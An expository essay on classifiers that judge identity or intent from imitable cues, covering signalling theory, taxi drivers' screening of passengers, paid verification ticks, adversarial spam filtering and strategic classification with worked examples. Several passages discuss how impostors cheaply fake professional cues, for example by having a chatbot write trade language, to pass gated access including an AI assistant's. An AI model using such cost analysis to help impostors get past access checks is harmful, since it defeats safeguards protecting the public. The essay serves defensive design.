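# Classifying intent and identity from cues that adversaries can cheaply imitate

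## What these classifiers infer, and why imitation defeats them

Many decisions about strangers depend on their identity, intent or allegiance, which nobody can observe directly. A bank wants to know whether the person moving money out of an account owns it. An AI assistant that gets a question about drug doses may need to know whether the person asking is a nurse, and a soldier at a checkpoint needs to know whether the driver of an approaching car means to attack. Whoever decides has to rely on observable cues, such as a password, a writing style, a uniform or a face. A *classifier* is any procedure that sorts people by such cues, whether it is a trained model, a written rule or a guard's judgment from experience.

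These classifiers can work well while nobody has a reason to interfere with them. Once passing brings a reward, people who lack the property learn which features count in their favour and begin to display them. The features then gradually stop distinguishing these people from those who have the property.

### Two problems of trust

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta set out this difficulty in their 2001 chapter "Trust in Signs". They considered a person who must decide whether to rely on someone else, and who stands to lose if let down. That person needs to know whether the other has qualities such as honesty or good nature, which can't be observed. In *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*, Beckert (2005) explains that Bacharach and Gambetta called these hidden qualities *krypta*, and the visible signs from which people infer them *manifesta*.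 Clothing, body language, age and corporate logos are all manifesta.

A *hidden property* is a fact that a classifier has to establish but cannot observe. A *cue* is any observable feature that the classifier uses as evidence of that property. The *receiver* is the person, institution or AI system that reads the cue and decides.

The primary problem of trust is deciding whether to trust a person. Reading cues helps, but anyone who knows which cues the receiver looks for has a motive to display them, so the receiver must also decide whether to believe the cues. Bacharach and Gambetta called this the "secondary problem of trust", and Cook reports in *Trust in Society*, the collection that includes their chapter, that they considered it the central problem. The secondary problem can arise even when the primary one is settled. A bank manager who takes a call from a client of thirty years may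 fully trust the client but still not know whether the voice on the line is the client's.

Identity matters here partly because people often use it to predict conduct. Bacharach and Gambetta argued, according to Cook, that people treat a shared clan or home town as a sign of trustworthiness because they believe the two go together. A receiver who reasons like this makes two inferences, from the cue to the identity and from the identity to the likely conduct. Either can fail without any deceit. A firm that gives dangerous software only to qualified engineers may identify engineers perfectly and still give it to one with a grudge. Imitation targets the inference from cue to identity, and can defeat it even when the receiver has chosen a sensible property and a cue that is normally associated with it.

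Senders are the people being classified. A *genuine sender* has the hidden property, and an *unqualified sender* lacks it. A *mimic* is an unqualified sender who displays the cue in order to pass as genuine. Not all unqualified senders are mimics, because many never try to pass and a few show the cue by accident. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, point out that everyone gains from being trusted, whatever their intentions. Honest people therefore have a reason to offer credible information about themselves, and dishonest people have a reason to create a false impression. When a cue becomes common among mimics, genuine senders who rely on it need another way to be believed.

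Beckert adds that the person who wants to be trusted acts first, choosing what to display from a wide range of options. The receiver can then do little except accept or refuse.

### Signals and indices

Cues differ in how easily a mimic can produce them. The standard division comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) dealt with how states communicate and bargain when each has reasons to deceive the others. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* credits him with separating signals of intention, which an actor can send "on the cheap", from indices of how the actor will behave, which are too costly or too much a part of the actor to fake. A government's announcement that it wants peace is a signal, since a government planning an attack could announce the same thing.

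The vocabulary has changed since 1970, and Snyder notes that scholars now commonly speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead. Here, a *signal* is a cue that someone deliberately displays to influence whoever is judging, and it may or may not be costly. An *index* is a cue that is physically or causally tied to the hidden property, so those who lack the property cannot easily produce it. A fingerprint, for example, is an index of being the same person who gave a print last year. Some cues that Jervis counted as indices are costly signals under these definitions, because anyone willing to sacrifice enough could produce them. A costly signal is reliable when sending it is worthwhile for genuine senders but not for unqualified ones.

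Many cues do not start out as signals. A person with a regional accent may not know that listeners treat it as evidence. They find out when a stranger becomes warmer or colder on hearing them speak, and can then exaggerate or suppress the accent. Suppression is also a form of mimicry. Bacharach and Gambetta treated hiding a damaging feature as a special case in which the mimic displays the absence of the bad sign. Actors can sometimes manipulate indices too, and Jervis examined how they do it.

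### Mimics in nature and in society

Biologists studied the same structure long before social scientists did. In *Batesian mimicry*, a harmless species evolves to resemble a harmful one and so escapes predators that have learned to avoid the harmful one. The hornet hoverfly (*Volucella zonaria*) has no sting but looks much like the European hornet (*Vespa crabro*), which does. A bird that avoids large insects with yellow and dark bands will spare both. The bird is the receiver, the sting is the hidden property and the bands are the cue. If harmless flies become common relative to hornets, birds will more often eat a banded insect without harm, and the bands will then protect both species less well. Resemblance need not involve deceit. In Müllerian mimicry, species of wasp and bee that all sting share warning colours, so the cue is accurate for all of them.

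People can deliberately copy a cue the day they hear about it, whereas natural selection takes many generations to improve a fly's disguise. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) defines a social mimic as a member of one social category who pretends to belong to another in the hope of some benefit. Its examples include a minor buying alcohol with a fake driving licence, a taxpayer misstating income, an Irish Republican Army operative posing as a non-combatant when the authorities in Northern Ireland stop him, and a Tutsi pretending to be a Hutu to survive the Rwandan genocide of 1994. As the last example shows, "mimic" describes what someone does to a classifier and does not imply who is in the right.

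Fearon also stresses that mimicry is strategic. The number of people who attempt it depends on how hard receivers look for it, which in turn depends on how many attempts they expect. A measurement of a cue's reliability may therefore stop being accurate once receivers start to act on it.

### What imitation is not

Two problems besides imitation can make a classifier fail after it has passed its tests, and their remedies differ from those for imitation.

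Imitating a cue differs from adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice and causes an image classifier to mislabel it. That attack exploits a blind spot in the model. The altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat to people, and a model that recognised images as people do would label it correctly. A mimic's input, by contrast, really does contain the cue. If a classifier admits people who write like doctors, and an impostor submits a text that reads exactly as a doctor's would, the classifier has identified the style correctly. It fails because someone can write like a doctor without having a medical degree, so even a perfect recogniser of medical prose would admit the impostor every time.

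Accuracy can also fall because of drift, in which the relation between cue and property changes even though nobody is faking the cue. For example, a profession may adopt new jargon, so that its younger members no longer write the way the classifier learned to expect. Retraining on recent examples will often fix this, but retraining against mimics gives them new cues to copy, and they may well succeed. A fall in accuracy isn't enough to distinguish drift from imitation, so it helps to know which group changed. In the jargon example, genuine senders moved away from the cue, whereas in imitation unqualified senders move towards it.

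### A running example

As an invented example, suppose a service offers a restricted tool to professionals. Of 10,000 people who might apply, 9,000 are genuine professionals and 1,000 are not. The *base rate*, the share of unqualified applicants before anyone looks at a cue, is therefore 10%. The service decides by a single cue, such as whether applicants describe their work in the ordinary language of the trade. At first, 90% of the genuine applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones show the cue. Later, as people learn about the cue, 90% of the unqualified applicants show it.

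| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine people who show the cue | 8,100 of 9,000 | 8,100 of 9,000 |
| Unqualified people who show the cue | 100 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1 |
| Share genuine among those who show the cue | 98.8% | 90% |
| Share genuine among those who do not | 50% | 90% |

The *likelihood ratio* is the rate at which genuine senders show the cue divided by the rate at which unqualified senders do. Before the copying, it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. The prior odds that a given person is genuine are 9 to 1, and multiplying them by the ratio gives 81 to 1, or 98.8%, for someone who shows the cue. After the copying, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, so the service learns nothing from the cue.

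If every unqualified applicant copied the cue while a tenth of the professionals still neglected to show it, the ratio would fall to 0.9, and the cue would even count slightly against whoever displayed it. This could happen in practice. Beckert cites the economist Partha Dasgupta for the possibility that an untrustworthy person will invest more in looking trustworthy than an honest one does.

A *false acceptance* lets in someone unqualified, and a *false rejection* turns away someone genuine. Before the copying, there are 100 false acceptances (10% of the unqualified) and 900 false rejections (10% of the genuine). Afterwards there are 900 false acceptances and still 900 false rejections, so the service turns away as many real professionals as before but no longer benefits from doing so. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide to these errors. The uncopied cue sorts 90% of people correctly,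 but so would admitting everybody, because nine in ten are genuine.

The base rate matters as much as the cue does. If the population is reversed, so that 1,000 people are genuine and 9,000 are not, and the cue still appears in 90% of the genuine people and 10% of the rest, then 900 people in each group show it. The likelihood ratio is still 9, but someone who shows the cue now has only a 50% chance of being genuine. A cue that worked well among ordinary applicants may therefore be inadequate for a tool that mostly attracts impostors.

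Fearon also uses Bayes' rule to find the share of mimics among those who show a cue. If *β* is the base rate of unqualified people and *F* is the fraction of them who try to pass, the share is *βF* / (*βF* + 1 − *β*). The formula assumes that every genuine sender shows the cue and loses nothing by doing so. With *β* at 0.1 and *F* at 0.9, it gives 9.1%. The running example has a slightly higher figure, 10%, because some of its professionals fail to show the cue.

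Whether a given share is good enough depends on the stakes. In the model of Przepiorka and Diekmann, a receiver trusts someone only if the chance of meeting a trustworthy partner exceeds a threshold that the payoffs determine. Suppose the service gains one unit by admitting a professional and loses *L* units by admitting an unqualified person. With no cue, the service should admit everyone if *L* is below 9 and no one if it is above. With an uncopied cue, people who show it are worth admitting if *L* is below 81, and people who don't are worth admitting only if *L* is below 1, so the service does best by following the cue when *L* is between 1 and 81. Once mimics have copied the cue, both groups contain nine professionals for every unqualified person, so the service should again admit everyone if *L* is below 9 and no one if it is above.

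Beckert doubts that people read cues in such an orderly way. Senders have become more aware of what their displays achieve and invest more in them, and receivers face so many signals, so many of them new, that they are unlikely to interpret them rationally. This seems a fair objection to signalling theory as an account of how people come to trust one another. It is a weaker objection to the arithmetic, because a cue's likelihood ratio in a given population does not depend on how carefully anyone reads it.

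A harder practical problem is that the service would not have the table. Fearon observes that one might know how many people in a population are aged 15 to 20, and how many of that age group sellers have caught with a fake identity card, without knowing how many carry one. Similarly, the service would see the number of people showing the cue rise from 8,200 to 9,000, but an influx of real professionals could produce the same rise.

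## What a cue costs the honest and what it costs the faker

A service that cannot count the impostors among its applicants can still estimate what it would cost them to pass, even before anyone has begun to copy the cue. The first step in building or judging a classifier is therefore to list what each cue costs a genuine sender and what it would cost an unqualified one.

### The separating condition

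Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how these two costs determine whether a cue carries information. In his model, an employer can observe workers' education but not which of two groups they belong to, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive in the model, but *y* units of it cost a less productive worker *y* and a more productive one *y*/2, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

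Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. Workers then have no reason to get any amount of education other than *y\** or zero. Less productive workers get 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, so they choose none if *y\** is above 1. More productive workers get 2 − *y\**/2 with it, which is better than 1 if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and each round of hiring confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive.

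Spence called the difference in costs a "critical assumption". If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. He added that a cue may be informative for some jobs and useless for others, because its cost may be correlated with one hidden ability but not another.

The *separating condition* generalises the example. Let *V* be what passing is worth, *G* what the cue costs a genuine sender and *U* what it costs an unqualified one. The cue separates the two when *G* < *V* < *U*, because only genuine senders then gain by displaying it. In Spence's model, *V* is the extra wage of 1, and the condition becomes *y\**/2 < 1 < *y\**.

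Suppose passing an employer's screening is worth 100 to any applicant. A letter tailored to the job costs a genuine applicant 20, because they only have to describe work they already do. It costs an unqualified applicant 120, because they must first learn enough about the work to sound convincing. Genuine applicants gain 80 by writing and unqualified ones would lose 20, so only genuine applicants write. If software then cuts both costs to 1, every applicant gains 99 by writing, so they all write. Economists have since been able to test this prediction on real job applications.

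A cue deters fakers only if faking it costs more than the prize is worth, however wide the gap between the two costs. If the software had cut the honest applicant's cost to 10 and the faker's to 90, faking would still cost nine times as much as honesty, but every unqualified applicant would do it because the prize is worth 100. The original letter, which costs a faker 120, would also stop separating the two groups if the prize rose to 130. A check that protects a small discount may therefore be too weak to protect a large loan.

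Even a cue that separates two groups perfectly may not be worth having. In Spence's example with equal numbers of more and less productive workers, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, if nobody signalled. With signalling, less productive workers get 1, and more productive ones get less than 1.5 after the cost of their education. Everyone would be better off without the signal, but nobody can gain by giving it up alone. More productive workers can gain from signalling when they are scarce. If nine in ten workers are less productive, the average wage without signalling is only 1.1, while a more productive worker who meets an education requirement of 1.2 is left with 1.4.

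In experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, Przepiorka and Diekmann let people send a costly signal before a partner decided whether to trust them. The option did not raise overall trust, and in some conditions it lowered it. They attribute this to the many participants who honoured trust even when they had a selfish reason to betray it. When most people are trustworthy, a receiver gains little from making them prove it.

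### Honest signals need not be expensive

Biologists came to costly signals through a different puzzle, which was why animals make displays that seem wasteful or dangerous. A peacock's tail takes energy to maintain and exposes the bird to predators, and a gazelle that sees a lion may jump up and down before it runs. *Notes on signaling theory*, a 2005 draft from MIT, recounts that the biologist Amotz Zahavi explained such displays in 1975 with his *handicap principle*, which held that signals must be costly to be reliable. Only a very fit gazelle can waste time in front of a lion and still escape. Many biologists resisted the idea, partly because Zahavi had been vague about why cost should produce reliability. In 1990 Alan Grafen modeled it with game theory and showed that costly signaling could be evolutionarily stable, which means that no animal would do better by switching to another strategy.

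The biologists Szabolcs Számadó, Dustin Penn and colleagues have argued that honest signals need not be expensive, because honesty depends on what cheating would cost and not on what honest senders pay. The separating condition supports them. It requires *G* to be below *V* but sets no lower limit on *G*, so a cue that is free for genuine senders works if faking it costs 120. Grafen's model is consistent with this, since a display in it costs a weak animal more than a strong one, and that difference keeps the display honest. A designer who believes that honest signals must be expensive will add fees and paperwork for genuine applicants and expect reliability in return.

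The table compares some invented cues when passing is worth 100.

| Cue | Cost to a genuine sender | Cost to an unqualified sender | Who displays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter, before the software | 20 | 120 | Only genuine senders |
| Tailored letter, after the software | 1 | 1 | Everyone |
| Cue that genuine senders have anyway | 0 | 120 | Only genuine senders |
| Fee of 90 | 90 | 90 | Everyone |
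| Fee of 110 | 110 | 110 | No one |

The free cue separates genuine applicants from fakers as well as the original letter did, and it saves each genuine applicant 20. The fee doesn't separate them, however high it is.

*The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena* (Cronk, 2005) distinguishes *efficacy costs*, which a sender incurs to get a message across, from *strategic costs*, which make the message believable. For example, some women spend a lot of time and money on cosmetics, but the spending has no systematic link to the health or youth that some of them hope to convey, so it doesn't guarantee either. For this reason, Cronk finds "hard-to-fake" a more useful label than "costly". He also warns that researchers who choose behaviours to study because they look costly bias their results in favour of costly signalling.

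Cronk adds that hard-to-fake signals develop where senders and receivers have conflicting interests as groups but a particular sender and receiver want the same thing. Lions and gazelles are enemies, but when a gazelle can outrun a lion, both gain by skipping the chase. Genuine applicants are in a similar position, and they will often accept a check that is little trouble for them but would be ruinous for an impostor.

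### Where the cost of faking comes from

A cue can be hard to produce without the property it indicates. A bull moose's antlers can weigh 60 pounds, which a weak animal could not carry. *Notes on signaling theory* adds that the resource a cue uses up has to be in the same domain as the hidden property. Carrying antlers takes strength, so they are evidence of strength. A full set of cycling clothes costs money, which is no evidence that the wearer rides well.

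A physical constraint can make a cue impossible to fake, at least for a time. A tiger marks its territory by scratching trees, and a small tiger can't reach as high as a big one. High scratches are therefore an index of size, and they take the big tiger no extra effort. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper, who used this example, joked that the index would fail if small tigers learned to stand on boxes. People are good at getting around such constraints. A winter tan was fairly reliable evidence that someone had the time and money to travel somewhere sunny, until tanning parlours began selling tans to people with much less of either. Cronk counts speaking a local dialect fluently, with the right accent, among the cues that outsiders can hardly ever fake, but that judgment depends on outsiders having to do the talking themselves.

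The third source is punishment afterwards. Some sparrows have dark patches on the chest that indicate their rank, and a bigger patch takes almost no extra resources to grow. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) describes how other birds harass, fight or exclude a sparrow when they discover that its patch, or *status badge*, is misleading. Biologists think this retaliation stops false badges from spreading. They call the badge a *conventional signal* because only convention connects its form to its meaning. Many human cues are also conventional signals. Anyone could fit a siren to a private car to get through traffic, but most people think the likely punishment outweighs the convenience. Protective emblems in war, such as the red cross, also depend on punishment to deter misuse.

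Deceivers can be punished indirectly. Ground squirrels and vervet monkeys ignore individuals that often give false signals. People also gossip, so a liar can lose the trust of many who never heard the lie. But these punishments require someone to detect the deception and identify the deceiver. Marsili points out that speakers can lower the risk by making claims in a form they can later disown. For instance, someone who reposts a false claim online can say they were only passing it on. Someone with an anonymous account they can abandon risks even less.

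Production and physical constraint determine the *faking cost*, which is everything a mimic must spend or risk to display the cue, apart from the penalty for getting caught. The penalty should be counted separately because new software can cut the faking cost to almost nothing without changing the penalty. If *D* is the penalty a mimic expects, after allowing for the chance of escaping it, the separating condition becomes *G* < *V* < *U* + *D*. Genuine senders may also fear a false accusation, and that risk belongs in *G*.

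### How taxi drivers judge passengers

Taxi drivers in dangerous cities have seconds to judge how easily an honest passenger could show a cue and how hard it would be for an attacker to fake it. Gambetta and Hamill, in *Streetwise* (2005), studied how drivers in Belfast and New York decide whom to carry. Belfast drivers mainly feared sectarian attack, and New York drivers feared robbery. At least 250 drivers of New York livery cabs, which passengers normally book by phone, were murdered between 1990 and May 2002.

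The researchers interviewed 45 drivers and dispatchers in Belfast in 2001 and then 63 drivers in New York. They also sat in dispatch offices, rode along with drivers and took many rides while posing as customers. They talked to passengers too, including some whom drivers tended to find threatening and, in Belfast, three robbers and ten people who had run off without paying. They expected drivers to discount any cue that a villain could easily produce and to look for cues that only a real passenger could.

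This is largely what Gambetta and Hamill found. A smile, a business suit or a skullcap did not reassure a driver, since any criminal could put one on. The same cue became persuasive when it came with something harder to arrange, such as a business address for the suit or a synagogue for the skullcap. Möllering (2006), in a review of the book, lists the drivers' preferences in full. They preferred older passengers to younger ones, women to men, white passengers to Black ones, richer passengers to poorer ones, single passengers to groups, people they knew to strangers, and callers to people who hailed them in the street. Drivers in Belfast also preferred passengers of their own religion, and Spanish-speaking drivers in New York preferred passengers of their own ethnic group. Drivers liked people who seemed self-absorbed, candid and calm. They lose money whenever they refuse a fare, and according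 to The Times Literary Supplement's *Entry Points*, they usually did so only after seeing at least two or three bad signs.

Some cues made sense only locally. Möllering notes that being sober on a Saturday night in Belfast was suspicious, and that New York drivers particularly dreaded teenage girls. An outsider judging cues from first principles would probably have got both wrong.

Drivers who were still in doubt probed further, either before letting the passenger in or during the ride. Belfast drivers knew which streets, pubs and clubs were Catholic and which were Protestant, so they could ask about things a local would know. Such questions were easy for the driver to ask and for a local to answer, but an attacker from the other side would have had to learn the area beforehand. Passengers sometimes used easily imitated signals just to get a driver to stop, so that they could then offer better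 evidence. The Black writer Lawrence Otis Graham, for example, bought copies of the *Wall Street Journal* to wave at passing cabs.

Others had no practical way to prove themselves. In Social Science Bites' *Diego Gambetta on Signaling Theory* (2021), Gambetta says that even Black drivers in New York would not pick up young Black people, for whom proving they were real passengers was "too costly". *G* exceeded *V*, and genuine passengers went without the service. Age and skin colour are hard to fake but are poor evidence of intention, since the great majority of young Black people who hail a cab only want a ride.

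The study is better evidence of how drivers reason than of whether they are right. A driver who refuses a passenger never finds out whether that person was dangerous, as The Times Literary Supplement observes, so mistaken suspicions can survive indefinitely. Möllering objects that the cues sorted passengers only partly, even in combination, and that drivers often said they went by gut feeling. He thinks the more interesting question is how drivers trust at all on such inconclusive evidence. Gambetta and Hamill think gut feelings have an underlying logic, but interviews can't settle whether they do, and the two researchers had rejected controlled tests with photographs or money games as too artificial. Möllering cites some support from James Henslin, who drove a cab in St Louis in the 1960s and found that drivers there also judged passengers by sex, age, ethnicity, neighbourhood and sobriety.

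### One price for everybody

Twitter's blue tick once marked accounts that the company had verified as belonging to the public figures they named. In late 2022 the company began selling the tick by subscription. Jonathan R. Goodman, who studies signalling systems at Cambridge, reports in Sapiens' *Twitter’s Blue Tick Is a Fake Signal* that many fake accounts for politicians then appeared and spread disinformation, some of it as a joke. Twitter quickly fixed this, but readers could no longer learn much from the tick. Goodman compares it to a PhD that anyone could get by paying a university US$15 a month.

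The subscription, like the fees in the table above, cost honest and dishonest users the same. A cue with equal costs can still be useful if the two groups value passing differently. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's model, trustworthy and untrustworthy people pay the same amount for a signal. If the receiver believes them, the trustworthy expect a long series of profitable dealings, while the untrustworthy expect to profit from a single betrayal. When the price falls between those two gains, only trustworthy people have reason to pay it. For example, a new employee who moves house to be near the office pays the same removal bill whether or not they plan to stay, but the move makes sense only if they do.

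The blue tick is probably worth more to fraudsters than to most honest users, who gain little from it. A fraudster who impersonates a bank may make thousands from one account, so a higher fee would drive out the honest users first. A flat fee can still hinder spammers who need thousands of accounts that each earn very little, but it offers much less protection against someone who needs only one.

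The benefit of showing a cue also varies among genuine senders, so a missing cue is hard to interpret. *Countersignalling* means declining to signal because the receiver already has good evidence. Gambetta and Székely (2014), in *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness*, tested it with a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give another. Participants first played without knowing that their generosity would matter later. They then learned that future partners would see a somewhat inaccurate report of their choice before deciding whether to trust them. They also learned that they could play a second time and have that choice reported accurately.

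People who had been miserly or generous the first time tended not to play again, the miserly because they were resigned to their record and the generous because they were content with theirs. Those in between were the most likely to play again, many of them to avoid being mistaken for the miserly. If this carries over to other settings, a classifier that counts a missing signal against everyone will penalise some of the best candidates. It also means that *V* should include only what the cue adds to the evidence the receiver already has.

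### Filling in the price list

The list needs a row for each combination of cue and likely mimic, and the following steps will fill one in.

1. Name the hidden property and the people who might fake it. A prankster and a professional fraudster have different skills and want different things, so they need separate rows.
2. Estimate what passing is worth to a genuine sender and to the mimic. Include everything the mimic could do with one success, such as reselling access.
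3. Estimate what the cue costs genuine senders in money, time and embarrassment. Look at those who would find it hardest, since an average for all New York passengers would have hidden the young Black passengers whom drivers refused.
4. Find the cheapest way to fake the cue, which may be quite unlike the way genuine senders come by it. A medical degree takes years, but writing "I am a doctor" takes seconds. The most direct method is to ask people who lack the property to try, with current tools, and to record what they spend. Spread any one-off cost over all the attempts it serves: a program that costs 1,000 to write and produces 10,000 letters adds only 0.1 to each.
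5. Multiply the penalty by the chance that a mimic will suffer it. For mimics whom nobody could trace, enter zero.
6. Check whether *V* lies between the genuine sender's cost and the mimic's total, using each side's own *V* if they differ. Use a low estimate of the faking cost as well as a typical one. If faking costs are spread evenly between 60 and 180, the average is 120, but a third of unqualified senders would still gain by paying for a prize of 100.

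Part of the list for the service that offers a restricted tool to professionals might look like this. The figures are invented, and passing is again worth 100 to everyone.

| Cue | Cost to a genuine applicant | Cheapest way to fake it | Faking cost | Expected penalty | Date of estimate | Separates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the work in trade language | 1 | Ask a chatbot to write it | 1 | 0 | November 2026 | No |
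| Gives a professional licence number | 1 | Copy one from a public register | 2 | 30 | November 2026 | No |
| Answers a call to the employer's published number | 5 | Bribe someone who works there | 150 | 20 | November 2026 | Yes |

The date matters because faking tends to get cheaper as people invent new methods. Each entry should record when the attempt took place, which tools the testers used and what those tools cost. An entry of "impossible" should mean only that nobody managed it on that date by those means. A new tool that could help fake the cue is a reason to repeat the attempt at once.

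A rough calculation gives the latest date for the next attempt. If the faking cost halves every *h* months and the penalty stays the same, the cue stops separating after *h* × log₂(*U* / (*V* − *D*)) months. If *h* is 12, the tailored letter, with a faking cost of 120 and no penalty, would last about three months, the phone call in the table about eleven months, and a cue with a faking cost of 800 three years. *h* is unknown at first, but two dated attempts at the same cue give a first estimate, which is a reason to keep old entries when adding new ones.

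## Predicting how far accuracy will fall

The list of what it takes to fake each cue treats the cues separately, but most classifiers add several cues into a score, and a mimic rarely needs to fake all of them. To predict how far accuracy will fall, a designer must work out how much people are able and willing to change their scores, and who will pass as a result. Some of the earliest systematic work on this calculation concerned junk email.

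### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gains by sorting messages correctly and loses by making mistakes, most of all by blocking legitimate mail. The spammer gains when a message gets through, but each change to the message reduces that gain, and the spammer won't change it so much that it no longer sells the product.

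The filter in their study was naive Bayes, then the standard method. It adds up the evidence from each word and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than getting through is worth. In one version, the spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message. In another, the cost of a word depended on its length. In a third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

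The filter can respond by running the same calculation backwards. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probability towards the message being spam. The researchers tried both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

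| What the spammer could do | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Swap words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When spammers added 20 words to each message, all of their spam got past the ordinary filter. The other filter did about as well as if nobody had tampered with the mail, and it blocked at most one legitimate message in each test. But the conditions favored it, because each side knew the other's costs and the spammers assumed that they faced an ordinary filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels, so repeated retraining may not lead to stable performance.

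### A pass mark of 60

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features, at a cost, to get the result they want. Its standard model, from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), has three steps.

1. The designer publishes a rule.
2. Each person starts with some features *x* and can change them to *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*). People who would fail look for the cheapest *x′* that passes, and move there if the gain from passing exceeds the cost.
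3. The rule judges everyone on their new features. The designer wants the decisions to match the hidden property, which the move has not changed.

The designer therefore has to choose the rule that will be most accurate after people have adapted to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that notices pupils from homes with many books do better. If the school used the number of books to select pupils, parents could buy books that nobody would read.

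Suppose 1,000 people apply, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The 400 who score 60 or more are genuine, and the other 600 are not. Passing is worth 30 to everyone and each extra point costs 2, so applicants can raise their scores by up to 30/2 = 15 points without a net loss. Assume that those who would just break even also raise their scores.

With a pass mark of 60, the 150 unqualified people who score between 45 and 60 raise their scores enough to pass. Accuracy falls from 100% to 85%, and 27% of those who pass are unqualified. The designer can restore 100% accuracy by raising the mark to 75, because reaching it is just worthwhile for a person who scores 60 and not worthwhile for anyone who scores lower.

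*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any weighted sum of cues, raising the pass mark by the most that people can add to their scores gives everyone the decision they would have got if nobody had gamed the score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a smaller example in which moving the mark from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy. The adjustment can't make a score more accurate than it was before gaming, so unqualified people who would have passed honestly still pass.

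If a point costs *c*, the new mark has to be 60 + 30/*c*. At a price of 1 it is 90, and at 0.75 it reaches 100, the top of the scale. Below 0.75, no mark keeps out all the unqualified people. At 0.5, even a mark of 100 lets in everyone who starts at 40 or above, including 200 who are unqualified. If software then cuts the price to 0.2, people can afford to climb 150 points, more than the whole scale. Someone who scores 0 can buy a perfect score for 20, so no mark separates the qualified from the unqualified. The designer must then admit everybody or nobody, unless there are other cues to use or a way to check claims against independent evidence. A designer can easily work out the price at which a score fails, here 0.75, before anyone relies on it.

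### The cheapest cue sets the distance

When a score combines several cues, people raise it through whichever cue adds the most points for the money. Suppose the score is a test result plus half of an essay mark, and each extra point costs 2 on the test and 0.4 on the essay. Raising the total by one point then costs 2 through the test, or 0.8 through the essay, because it takes two essay points. Everyone therefore works on the essay, and a person willing to spend 30 can gain 30/0.8 = 37.5 points instead of the 15 they could gain through the test. Including the essay makes the whole score much easier to game, although the test is as hard to fake as before.

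If the designer counts only a fifth of the essay mark, each point of the total costs 2 by either route, and people can again raise their total by only 15. A cue that is a fifth as expensive to fake should get no more than a fifth of the weight, unless it is informative enough to justify a higher mark. Hardt and colleagues take this further for separable costs, where each position has a price and moving up costs the difference. The best rule is then to admit everyone whose features would cost at least a set amount to acquire.

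They tested the idea on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site that recommends places. Half of the reviews were spam. They gave each of 15 features a rough score for how much changing it would hinder a spammer. Leaving out a web link or phone number scored high because it defeats the purpose of most spam, while changing the number of words scored low. They then simulated how spammers would respond. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and when the assumed scores were substantially wrong. This is encouraging for designers who mostly have to guess the scores, though the simulated spammers could use only the tricks that the simulation allowed.

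### What a higher mark costs genuine people

Raising the mark from 60 to 75 stops unqualified people from paying to raise their scores, but the 150 genuine people who score between 60 and 75, who paid nothing before, must now pay to be accepted. This harm to genuine people is the *social cost of strategic classification*. The paper of that name (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures it by the *social burden*, the least that a genuine person would have to pay to pass, averaged over all genuine people. The table shows the social burden for three marks.

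| Pass mark | Unqualified people who pass | Genuine people who must pay | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 67.5 | 75 | 75 | 1.4 |
| 75 | 0 | 150 | 5.6 |

Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any rule that is more accurate than the original mark also puts a larger burden on genuine people. They think the right choice will often lie between the two extremes. After a natural disaster, for example, an aid organisation can't afford to give much to people who game its rule, but the people who need help may find it very hard to change how they look on paper.

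The burden can also fall more heavily on one group if its genuine members have lower scores or pay more for each point. If some genuine applicants in the example pay 3 a point, they can climb only 10 points, so those who score between 60 and 65 can't reach a mark of 75. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to 0–100, where lenders typically require 58 for their best rates. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher threshold would add more to the burden on Black borrowers. The researchers assumed a cost per point rather than measuring it, so the data support the direction of this effect but not its size.

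A designer can spare genuine people some of the cost of raising their scores by making the decision partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* extends the model to rules that accept people with a published probability. In the example, suppose the chance of passing rises steadily from 0 at a score of 52.5 to 1 at 67.5. Each extra point adds one fifteenth to the chance, which is worth 2, the same as the point costs. Nobody gains by raising their score, and if the chance rose slightly more slowly, they would lose by it. The lottery gives the wrong result to about 38 of the 1,000 people, compared with 150 at a fixed mark of 60, and nobody spends anything on raising their score. Genuine applicants who score 65 and are rejected may still prefer to have had the chance to pay for a pass.

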